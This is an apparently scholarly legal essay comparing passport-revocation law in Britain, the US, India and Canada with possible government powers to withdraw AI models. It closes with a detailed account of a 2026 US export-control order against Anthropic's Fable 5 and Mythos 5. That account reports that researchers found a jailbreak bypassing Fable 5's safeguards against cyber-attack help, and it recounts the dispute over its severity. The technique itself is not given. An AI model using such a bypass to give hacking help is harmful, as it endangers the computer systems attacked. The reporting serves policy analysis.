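Many passport cases do not involve terrorism. The High Court's *Xhelilaj, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State* (2021) concerned Edmir Xhelilaj, who came to Britain in 2001, by his account as a child refugee from Macedonia. He became a British citizen in 2010 and received a passport. In 2018 he sent it to the Passport Office to support an application for his baby son, and officials kept it. The Macedonian authorities had no record of him, he had no birth certificate, and the stamps in his passport showed trips to Albania but none to Macedonia.

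In March 2020 the Home Office decided not to remove Xhelilaj's citizenship for fraud, explaining only that his case fell outside its policy. It still would not return his passport. Xhelilaj argued that the government could not accept him as a citizen and still doubt who he was.

The judge, Timothy Corner QC, thought that it could. The government has to prove fraud to take away citizenship, but an applicant has to prove his identity to get a passport, so both can fail if the evidence is thin on both sides. But because officials had already given Xhelilaj a passport once, they now needed "substantial, well-founded and cogent reasons" for keeping it from him, and the judge found that they had them. Xhelilaj had not given the court a witness statement, so before rejecting the claim, the judge gave him seven days to say whether he wanted to testify.

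The judge proposed a very different kind of hearing from MR's. He would decide for himself who Xhelilaj was, after hearing from him if he chose to give evidence, instead of deciding only whether the Home Secretary's view was reasonable. In a similar case shortly before, a judge had heard from a man who said he came from Kosovo and found that he came from Albania.

Applicants do sometimes win, and courts can move quickly. In early 2021 a mother challenged the Passport Office's refusal to issue passports to her children. The office had decided that she had no authority to apply for them. According to the High Court's judgment in *GA & Ors, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*, a judge refused the Home Secretary's request for two more weeks to file a first response. Three days later a judge let the claim go ahead and gave the government a week to file its evidence. The court held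 that the Passport Office's decision was "not rationally sustainable" on the evidence, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling that July, as the law firm Machins' *Mother challenges refusal to grant her children British passports* reports.

### How much discretion is left

The word "discretionary" is now misleading for ordinary applicants. A minister who refused a passport to a citizen of proven identity for a reason outside the published grounds would very probably lose in court. Mrs Justice Lang held in 2015 that the Home Secretary ought to follow the written policy when someone applies to renew a passport, and must act rationally, consistently and fairly. Mr Justice Burnett remarked in *Ali, Regina (on The Application of) v The Secretary of State*, a 2012 case about citizenship by descent, that Parliament had chosen not to provide a right of appeal. But a passport holder can still demand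 reasons and have a court rule on them, unlike Holmes's policeman, who could demand nothing when he lost his job.

Courts still largely defer to ministers when a passport is cancelled on national security grounds. The Court of Appeal said in XH's case that cancellation interferes almost completely with a person's freedom to leave the country and needs a strong justification. Even so, the claimants known as XH, AI, MR and AS all lost. The judges treat cancellation as a prediction about risk that ministers are better placed to make, and they do not require a hearing beforehand. In these cases, review seems to give the person a better explanation, often years late, and to put some pressure on officials to drop claims they cannot support.

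Part of even this protection depends on ministers. When XH and MR sued, European Union law gave them a right to move freely between member states, and the government had to justify restricting it. British citizens lost that right with Brexit. The judges in MR's case thought the European rules added nothing to the government's promise in its policy that withdrawal would be "necessary and proportionate." But a Home Secretary could weaken that promise by issuing a new statement. The duties to act fairly and rationally come from the courts and would survive. It is less certain that judges would still insist on a strong justification. The judge in Xhelilaj's case cited that standard in February 2021, but the dispute was about identity and did not test it.

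### Why ministers could not license AI this way

Ministers can run the passport system without an Act of Parliament because the Crown has long issued passports under its prerogative powers, but it has no such history of controlling the release of software. King James I tried to ban new buildings in London and the making of starch from wheat by proclamation. In the *Case of Proclamations* (1611), Chief Justice Coke and his fellow judges advised that the king could not create a new offence this way and had only the prerogatives that the law already allowed him.

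The courts have kept to Coke's rule. In *BBC v Johns* (1965), the BBC tried to avoid income tax by arguing that broadcasting was a function of the Crown. Lord Justice Diplock replied that it was "350 years and a civil war too late" to extend the prerogative. Requiring a minister's permission to release a frontier model would be a new prohibition of the kind Coke ruled out, so it would need an Act of Parliament or a power in an existing one.

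An order under the prerogative to take a model offline would probably fail, at least outside a war. In the *Miller* case of 2017, about leaving the European Union, the Supreme Court held that ministers cannot use the prerogative to change domestic law or take away rights under it. A minister might argue that the power is an old one applied to new circumstances, because the Crown has always had a role in defending the country and keeping the peace, and some AI models may threaten both. A 1980s case brought by the Northumbria Police Authority offers some support. The Court of Appeal let the Home Secretary supply riot equipment to police forces against a local authority's wishes, partly on the basis of a prerogative to keep the peace. But Williams notes that the judges relied on the fact that supplying equipment takes nothing away from anyone, and contrasted action to protect people with action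 that overrides their rights.

Without an Act, ministers could issue a certificate to models they had examined and withdraw it when they lost confidence, because a certificate by itself forbids nothing. This would be closer to what a passport really is. Developers could ignore the certificate, and it would start to work like a passport only if cloud companies or large customers insisted on seeing one, as airlines do with passengers.

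If Parliament did create an AI licence, ministers could revoke it only by the procedure in the Act. The Court of Appeal established this principle in *Laker Airways v Department of Trade* (1977). Freddie Laker's airline held a statutory licence to fly from Stansted to New York, and the statute allowed ministers to have it revoked only in certain circumstances. The government instead tried to make the licence worthless by using the royal prerogative to withdraw the airline's designation under a treaty with the United States. The court stopped this, and Lord Justice Roskill said ministers could not do indirectly what Parliament had barred them from doing directly.

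## Passports in the United States, India and Canada

British judges came to review passport decisions without holding that citizens have a constitutional right to travel. Judges in the United States, India and Canada recognised such a right under written constitutions. Governments in all three countries can still take away a passport on security grounds, but they must meet conditions that a minister cannot rewrite in a policy statement.

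### The limits on the American Secretary of State

In the 1950s the State Department refused passports to people it suspected of being Communists. One was the artist Rockwell Kent, who wanted to visit England and attend a peace conference in Helsinki. Officials told Kent why they thought he was a Communist and offered him a hearing. He eventually had one, where the main evidence against him was his own book. But the department would not process his application further until he stated under oath whether he had ever belonged to the party, and he refused on principle.

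In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of State had lacked the authority to refuse Kent a passport. Kent had been given reasons and a hearing, which is more than MR got before the Home Secretary cancelled his British passport in 2015. Five of the nine justices held that travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects, so only Congress could authorise restrictions on it. Congress had passed an Act saying that the Secretary of State "may grant and issue passports", without saying when he could refuse. The majority found that earlier Secretaries of State had settled on two reasons for refusal: doubts about a person's citizenship or allegiance, and unlawful conduct. They would not assume that Congress had silently approved a third reason based on political beliefs.

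The four dissenters read the history differently. Justice Clark pointed out that the department had refused passports to American Communists for years after the Russian Revolution. The majority thought such rulings were too scattered to count as a policy. It decided that Congress had not given the Secretary this power, so it did not decide whether Congress could.

That question reached the US Supreme Court six years later. A 1950 Act made it unlawful for members of a Communist organisation to apply for or use a passport once the organisation was under a final order to register with the government. After a federal board issued such an order against the Communist Party, the State Department revoked the passports of Herbert Aptheker and other party leaders in 1962. According to the Court's opinion, the revocations were upheld after a hearing. The hearing could do little to help them, because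 the ban was based on membership and a member could not avoid it by showing that a particular trip was harmless.

In 1964 the US Supreme Court struck the provision down because it restricted liberty "too broadly and indiscriminately". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* explains that the ban applied to the innocent as well as the guilty, whatever the purpose of the journey. Even under a clear Act of Congress, the government could not presume that everyone in a broad category was dangerous.

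### Why Philip Agee lost

Philip Agee worked for the CIA from 1957 to 1968, partly undercover. In 1974 he announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and drive them out of the countries where they worked. He and his collaborators then named hundreds of people. Gunmen attacked some of those whom Agee, his collaborators or the press had identified, but the government did not accuse him of inciting murder.

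In December 1979 an American consul delivered a letter to Agee in West Germany revoking his passport. The letter cited a regulation covering activities abroad that were causing, or likely to cause, "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy, and summarised his activities. It offered him a hearing in West Germany on five days' notice. Agee skipped the hearing and sued. To get a quick ruling on the law, he conceded for the purposes of the case that his activities met the regulation's test.

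Two lower courts ruled for Agee because Congress had never expressly authorised such revocations and the State Department had hardly ever made them. Seven justices of the US Supreme Court disagreed in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). They said that successive governments had openly claimed the power, and that Congress had left it alone when amending the passport laws in 1978. They also said that few people had behaved like Agee, so the small number of revocations did not show that the power had lapsed. One of the 1978 amendments made it unlawful to leave the country without a passport even in peacetime, so revoking a US passport has a legal effect that cancelling a British one does not have.

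The majority also rejected Agee's constitutional arguments. It treated travel abroad as a weaker freedom than travel between American states, and as subordinate to national security. It distinguished Agee's case from those of Kent and Aptheker because the government had penalised them for beliefs and membership, whereas it was trying to stop Agee's conduct. It held that the government may revoke a passport before a hearing where serious damage is substantially likely, and that Agee was owed only "a statement of reasons and an opportunity for a prompt postrevocation hearing."

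Lawyers often cite that sentence as the minimum the government must provide, but a footnote to it says the Court was not deciding whether the Constitution required even those steps. Agee's concession also limits the ruling. A hearing beforehand is of little use to someone who accepts the facts, and the justices confined their answer to "this record". They did not have to decide what the government owes a passport holder who denies being dangerous.

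Justice Brennan, dissenting with Justice Marshall, thought the majority had abandoned *Kent* while claiming to follow it. *Kent* had looked for a pattern of actual refusals, and the majority could name only three such occasions in 33 years. Brennan also mocked the idea that revocation restrained Agee's actions but not his speech. By that reasoning, he wrote, a 40-year prison sentence for criticising food stamps would also restrain only action, since the prisoner could go on criticising from his cell. He quoted the government's lawyer, who had told the Court that the Secretary could refuse a passport to someone who wanted to go to El Salvador to denounce American policy there. Justice Blackmun joined the majority but conceded that it was cutting back the earlier cases without saying so.

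### India moves passports into a statute

Until 1967 the Indian government issued and withdrew passports at its own discretion, much as the British government still does. Satwant Singh Sawhney travelled for his business, which imported, exported and manufactured car parts. In August and September 1966 officials wrote telling him to surrender his two passports. He asked them to reconsider and got no reply. When he sued, the government said that he had broken the terms of an import licence and might flee to avoid trial. It also argued that a passport was a political document issued at the pleasure of the President, and that no court could review the decision to withdraw one.

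In the Supreme Court of India's *Satwant Singh Sawhney vs D. Ramarathnam* (1967), three of the five judges ordered the government to cancel its decision to take Sawhney's passports. Under Article 21 of the Indian Constitution, nobody may lose their "personal liberty" except by a procedure established by law. The majority held that this liberty includes travel abroad. No law regulated passport refusals, so the government had no power to take the passports, however good its reasons. The majority's second ground, which did not depend on travel being a liberty, was that unlimited discretion violated the guarantee of equality in Article 14, because it let officials allow one person to travel and stop another without justification.

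The two dissenting judges agreed that a citizen should ordinarily get a passport and that a court could correct an unfair refusal. But they thought a statute would change little, because any workable law would have to leave officials the "utmost discretion". One MP later told the Lok Sabha (1967), the lower house of Parliament, that after this judgment people might claim a fundamental right to "racketeer in passports".

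The government responded within weeks by issuing a temporary ordinance, then introduced a bill to replace it, according to the upper house's record, the Rajya Sabha's *Passports Bill, 1967* (1967). The minister, M. C. Chagla, said in the Lok Sabha debate, printed as *Passports Bill* (1967), that the judgment had made the measure necessary. The resulting Passports Act listed the only grounds on which officials could refuse or impound a passport. They had to record their reasons and give the holder a copy on request, unless disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or the public interest. A holder could appeal, except against a decision by the central government.

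The dissenters' doubts about a statute looked well founded ten years later. Maneka Gandhi was a journalist and the daughter-in-law of Indira Gandhi, who had recently lost office as prime minister. On 4 July 1977 she received a letter saying that the government had impounded her passport "in public interest" and giving her seven days to surrender it. She asked for the reasons, and two days later the government refused to give them, also in the interest of the general public. It disclosed only after she sued that a commission of inquiry was likely to want her evidence.

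In *Maneka Gandhi vs. Union of India* (1978), the Supreme Court of India held that a procedure prescribed by law must be fair, just and reasonable. The Passports Act did not mention a hearing, so the judges read one into it. India's Attorney General objected that a holder with advance warning could use the passport to leave, an objection that later persuaded British judges. Justice Bhagwati accepted that officials might sometimes have to impound a passport before hearing the holder, but said the government still had to offer a hearing as soon as it had made the order. Justice Chandrachud added that a court could review a refusal to give reasons, since otherwise ministers could escape review by staying silent.

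Maneka Gandhi's case changed Indian law, but the Court did not order the government to return her passport. The Attorney General promised that the government would now hear her promptly, and most of the judges thought this cured its earlier failure to do so. LegalFly's *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* notes that the Court disposed of the case without a formal order, although Chief Justice Beg would have quashed the government's decision.

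### Canada keeps the prerogative

Canada has kept passports under executive control, whereas India replaced that control with a statute. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Passport Order* sets out grounds for refusal and revocation, and in 2026 it still stated that nothing in it limits the royal prerogative over passports. But since 1982 the Charter of Rights and Freedoms has given every citizen the right to enter, remain in and leave Canada. The government may limit a Charter right only by law, and only if it can show that the limit is reasonable and "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society".

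A Paris court convicted Fateh Kamel in 2001 of belonging to a criminal group that was preparing a terrorist act, and of helping to forge passports. He served half of an eight-year sentence and returned to Montreal in January 2005 on a passport valid only for that journey. In June he applied for an ordinary passport for a business trip to Thailand, where, according to the government's evidence, criminals traded heavily in passports. Canada's foreign minister refused on national security grounds.

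A Federal Court judge ruled in 2008 that the minister had treated Kamel unfairly, and that the national security ground was too vague to count as law. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, the government accepted the ruling on fairness. It appealed on the Charter, arguing that refusing a passport did not stop anyone leaving Canada. The Federal Court of Appeal replied in *Attorney General of Canada and Fateh Kamel* (2009) that this would mean interpreting the Charter "in an unreal world", since a Canadian can go almost nowhere without a passport.

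The government still won the appeal. The judges thought "national security" was clear enough for a court to apply and that the limit on Kamel's right was justified. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Terrorist's Charter Appeal of Denied Passport* (2009), they accepted that terrorist groups depend on passports, and that refusing a passport protected the reputation of Canadian passports and Canada's part in fighting terrorism. They also considered the refusal a minimal restriction, which is hard to reconcile with their remark about the unreal world.

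Because the ruling on fairness stood, the minister had to decide again, as the Federal Court's *Fateh Kamel and Attorney General of Canada* (2011) describes. Officials told Kamel in July 2009 that his conviction had prompted an investigation, and invited him to correct or add to the facts. In January 2010 they sent him a draft of their recommendation to the minister. He objected that it left out points in his favour, so they sent a second draft that responded to him, and he objected to that too. The minister received Kamel's comments with the file and refused him a passport again in June 2010, five years after he had applied.

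MR saw nothing comparable before he lost his British passport. The difference is partly due to the facts of the two cases. Kamel was in Montreal without a passport, so warning him carried little risk, and the central allegation against him was a public conviction, not secret intelligence.

In one Canadian case, the right to enter Canada obliged the government to issue an emergency passport to a citizen stranded abroad. Officials had promised Abousfian Abdelrazik the passport but refused it in April 2009. The Federal Court held in *Abdelrazik v. Canada (Minister of Foreign Affairs) et al* (2009) that the refusal breached his right to enter Canada and that the government had not justified the breach. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Court Orders Canadian Government to Bring Abdelrazik Home* (2009) quotes the judge as saying the government has "a positive obligation" to issue an emergency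 passport to a citizen who needs one to come home. In Hohfeld's terms, Abdelrazik had a claim, which British ministers still say no passport applicant has.

### How much the right changed

After these cases, the position of someone who loses a passport on security grounds looks like this:

| | United States | India | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the right | "Liberty" in the Fifth Amendment | "Personal liberty" in Article 21 | A citizen's right to enter and leave, in the Charter |
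| Basis of the power | An Act of Congress, read with long-standing policy | The Passports Act 1967 | The prerogative and the Passport Order |
| Reasons | Agee got them with the revocation | On request, with exceptions | Kamel got them during the second investigation |
| Chance to respond | Promptly afterwards, in Agee's case | Immediately after the order at the latest | Before the second decision, in Kamel's case |

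All three governments can still revoke passports, but they can no longer argue that a passport is a favour and that the holder isn't entitled to ask why it was revoked. The burden of justification shifted most in Canada, where the government has to defend any limit on the right. It shifted least in the United States, where the government never had to prove its case because of Agee's concession.

The right did little to help the people in the security cases. Agee and Kamel both lost, as the terrorism suspects did in Britain, and courts in all these countries gave the executive wide latitude in assessing danger. Its larger benefit is that the protections are harder to remove than those a British Home Secretary promises as policy. An Indian minister who wanted to stop giving hearings would have to overcome a constitutional ruling.

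### Does any of this protect a company?

These rulings rest on what travel means to a person. The justices in *Kent* said travel might be "as close to the heart of the individual" as the choice of what to eat or read. The Canadian right belongs to citizens. Losing permission to deploy a model may cost an AI developer a great deal of money, but it does not separate anyone from their family or strand them abroad, as losing a passport can.

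Sawhney travelled to trade in car parts, and Kamel wanted to go to Thailand on business, but the courts were protecting freedom of movement, and any benefit to business followed from that. The Supreme Court of India came closest to addressing commerce directly. Maneka Gandhi argued that losing her passport also infringed her freedom of speech and her right to work as a journalist. The judges held that going abroad is not in itself part of either right. An order to impound a passport could still violate them if its "direct and inevitable" effect was to stop someone speaking or working, and Chief Justice Beg gave the example of an international singer or dancer. Gandhi's claim failed because there was no evidence that she had been planning to travel for her journalism.

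An order to withdraw a model directly affects the developer's trade, so a developer could use this reasoning. Its protection would be weaker, though, because the Indian Constitution allows reasonable restrictions on trade in the interests of the general public.

Several rulings do not depend on personal liberty and should apply more easily to AI models. The Indian judges objected to unlimited discretion on grounds of equality, and a minister who can switch off one company's model and spare a competitor's raises the same concern. The American rule that the government may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later is not specific to travel, since it came from a case about suspending civil servants in sensitive jobs. American due process also protects some business licences directly. *Kent*'s narrow reading of the Secretary's powers is harder to transfer, because the justices reserved that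 approach for activities "natural and often necessary to the well-being of an American citizen."

In one respect, a company has a better argument for advance notice than a traveller. Governments refuse to give notice mainly because a suspect might board a plane. A company that runs a hosted model in known data centres cannot escape in that way, so a government would need another reason to skip the hearing, such as evidence that people were already using the model to do harm. If the model is open-weight, the government could again justify withholding notice, because a developer with a day's warning could publish the weights.

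### The people who use the model

The best argument for treating deployment more like travel concerns the users. In *Kent*, the justices valued travel partly because it informs people. They quoted the legal scholar Zechariah Chafee, who wrote that an American who has crossed the ocean need not rely on officials and a few newspaper correspondents for opinions about foreign policy. People now use AI models to look things up, test arguments and write. A government that withdraws a model cuts all its users off from a source of information, and as individuals they have the personal interests that the developer lacks.

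*Aptheker* strengthens this argument. An order that takes a model away from everyone because a few people might misuse it restricts the innocent along with the guilty, and a court could ask whether blocking certain requests or accounts would have been enough. The government would answer that the danger lies in the model's abilities, which screening users cannot remove. Whether that is true depends on the model, which is a good reason to make the government produce evidence.

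The argument has two weaknesses. First, someone who loses a passport can cross almost no borders, whereas someone who loses one model can usually use another, or books and the rest of the internet. Second, the Indian judges refused to treat everything that helps people speak as part of free speech, and the American majority in *Agee* classed revocation as a restraint on action. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Haig v. Agee* reports that some critics think the Court confused speech with conduct. A user would have a much stronger case if officials withdrew a model because they disliked its answers on politics than if they withdrew it for helping people break into computers.

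Users would also need standing to sue. Kent, Gandhi and Kamel each challenged a decision to refuse or take away their own passport. A user would be challenging an order addressed to the company, about a product the company could have discontinued at any time.

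## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone that night. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Like the cancellation of a passport, the order came in a letter on a minister's authority and took effect at once.

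### From release to shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), lets developers give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify.

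On licensing, the order says only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. That is narrower than the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested when it wrote that the order "explicitly bars" such licences. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Commerce could therefore turn to export controls without breaking the order, although doing so fitted badly with the policy Trump had just announced.

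Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was released for general use with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners doing defensive security work could use it.

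People close to Anthropic say the government had plenty of warning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one who said the company had notified officials of the release several times and they had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

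Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday evening and Friday morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. The officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, addressed to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

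Under the order's central instruction, Anthropic had to apply "until further notice" for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to a foreign person anywhere (News Times, 2026, republishing a Bloomberg report). Reuters reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

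David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said officials had warned Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In an extract reposted by the blogger Reece (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration "did this reluctantly" and that Anthropic's reaction was at odds with its reputation for caution. He denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company earlier in the year.

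Other officials gave different reasons. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. An unnamed official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that access had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. These reasons could all be true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a bypass but could do little about the government's defences.

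Anthropic replied that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that Lutnick had given no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the American and British governments, had not produced a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company thought that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the government's standard across the industry would halt new releases. It did not deny that officials had first asked it to withdraw the model.

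By 30 June Anthropic had examined Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and it now said that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. But Anthropic also said that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline did not keep this ability from Chinese intelligence.

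Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and the government published no evidence to check them against. The company also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. On the other side, Amazon had a financial stake in Anthropic's success, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

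The risk of further gaps is a better argument for the government than the flaws themselves. Only safeguards separated Fable 5's public users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and a gap found within three days might mean there were others. Anthropic replies that it had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would reach only harmless tasks, and that this breach went no further. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass. But when officials made their decision on a Friday afternoon, six companies had just called to warn them, and they did not have the results of the next two weeks' testing.

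Whether Anthropic unreasonably refused to cooperate is harder to judge. It later built a filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, so it could have agreed to work on one. But the filter took about two weeks to build, and promising one might not have satisfied officials who wanted the model withdrawn that day.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day from then on. Fortune (2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder, negotiated with Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

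On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list "at any time". A British Home Secretary who returns a passport has much the same freedom to change the decision later.

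Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited the bureau's evaluation of the risk the models "now" presented. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new filter, which passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

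Anthropic also promised the government more access to important new models before release, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued older work, and Anthropic presented all of it as voluntary. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had cited the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases as a sign of progress. The negotiations fit Mahoney and Karst's observation that a power to revoke includes a power to attach conditions, since a company whose main product is offline has strong reasons to accept terms that no statute requires.

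### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls exports through published rules about sensitive items, destinations and customers. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters, though public restrictions often follow them. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

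Three days after the release, Lutnick began requiring Anthropic to have a permission it had not needed before. Cancelling a passport is different because the Home Secretary takes back something the state issued, whereas Anthropic had never held a permission that Commerce could withdraw.

He relied on two provisions. Under the regulation 15 CFR 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The statute 50 USC 4817 covers emerging technologies essential to national security and allows interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence.

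The regulation fits the order poorly because the order also covered people such as French dentists and Canadian students. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The government could reply that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct use, and that a customer in Paris could pass on what the model produced, but that reasoning would also justify controls on many other products.

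The U.S. Code applies these controls to technology that agencies have identified through a joint process, which must include a period for public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process before it acted. The statute's wording more naturally describes an interim control as a quick way to control a technology that agencies have already identified, though the government might argue that such a control would be useless if it had to wait for public comment.

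The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents, but not engineers on work visas. Some of Anthropic's staff therefore lost access, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

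The order did not cover American users, but they lost access to the models too. Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that Anthropic did not collect users' nationality because it designs its products to protect privacy, and that it could have cut off far fewer people if it had. Even for an American business, confirming that the company was American would not have been enough, since some of its employees might be foreign.

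### Is using a hosted model an export?

Nobody seriously disputes that export law covers software and other intangible items. Loveless (2026) starts from this point in setting out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. A frontier model has both civilian and military uses, and export controls exist to govern such technology. If a bypass could give foreigners new ways to attack computers, officials had reason to treat access to the model as a security matter.

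A user of a hosted model receives its replies but not its weights. A rule against exporting the weights would be easy to defend, but it would affect some of Anthropic's staff and hardly any customers. For the order to cover ordinary users, Commerce needed to treat their conversations with the model as exports.

The bureau's own past rules mostly weigh against treating access to a model as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 bureau rule explaining that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, because access alone does not reveal the technology. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill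 to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover it.

Supporters of the order can argue that access to a model might give away part of the technology, because rivals can send it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned about Chinese companies doing this. But the comparison with object code weakens the argument, because the regulations do not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release.

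Rozenshtein suggests that a reply that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. The user does receive that reply. This argument could justify controls on dangerous replies. Unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters did not work, it would be a weaker justification for banning all use, since most use is not dangerous.

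Another objection is that the models, or at least their replies, count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The Harvard essay treats this protection as part of sanctions law but not of the export regulations. But the statute Lutnick cited forbids using the subsection he relied on to control anything the sanctions exemption covers. The objection may therefore be stronger than the essay suggests, although the government would deny that software able to write attack code is protected information.

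Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. A court would not have read the regulations afresh. If it had, it would probably have ruled against the government on ordinary customers.

### How little the courts can review

People who think a federal agency has acted unlawfully usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. But Congress exempted export controls from the Act's provisions on judicial review and from its main requirements on rulemaking and hearings (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

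A company can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power Congress gave it, but such a claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Commerce had barred a Chinese spinning company from receiving American exports over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. The company argued that the statute allowed such listings only for threats such as weapons and terrorism, and that its relevant part did not mention human rights. The court refused to suspend the listing. It said a challenger had to show that the agency had violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and that an ordinary mistake in reading the statute would not be enough.

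The judges added two points that would hurt Anthropic. They said that courts give the government extra deference on national security and foreign policy, and they doubted that a company could bring this kind of claim when an agency had broken only its own regulations. The best arguments about cloud computing and "release" rest on regulations, so a judge might never reach them. The arguments about public comment and informational materials rest on the statute and have a better chance, although Commerce could invoke a clause that lets it take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act.

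The exemption does not cover constitutional claims. The Chinese company had also alleged a denial of due process, but it did not rely on that claim when it asked for the suspension, so the appeals court did not rule on it.

A British passport holder has better protection than the developer in some respects. The Home Secretary's power over passports has no statutory basis, but since *Everett* judges have reviewed whether ministers used it fairly and rationally. Congress gave Lutnick his power by statute and exempted it from most of that review. Putting a power in a statute protects the people it affects only if the statute also lets a court examine how officials use it.

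Anthropic disputed the order but negotiated instead of suing. Its customer Legion Legaltech, a San Jose startup that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June. The company complained that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, TechSpot reports. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded the export statute. It also raised the informational-materials objection.

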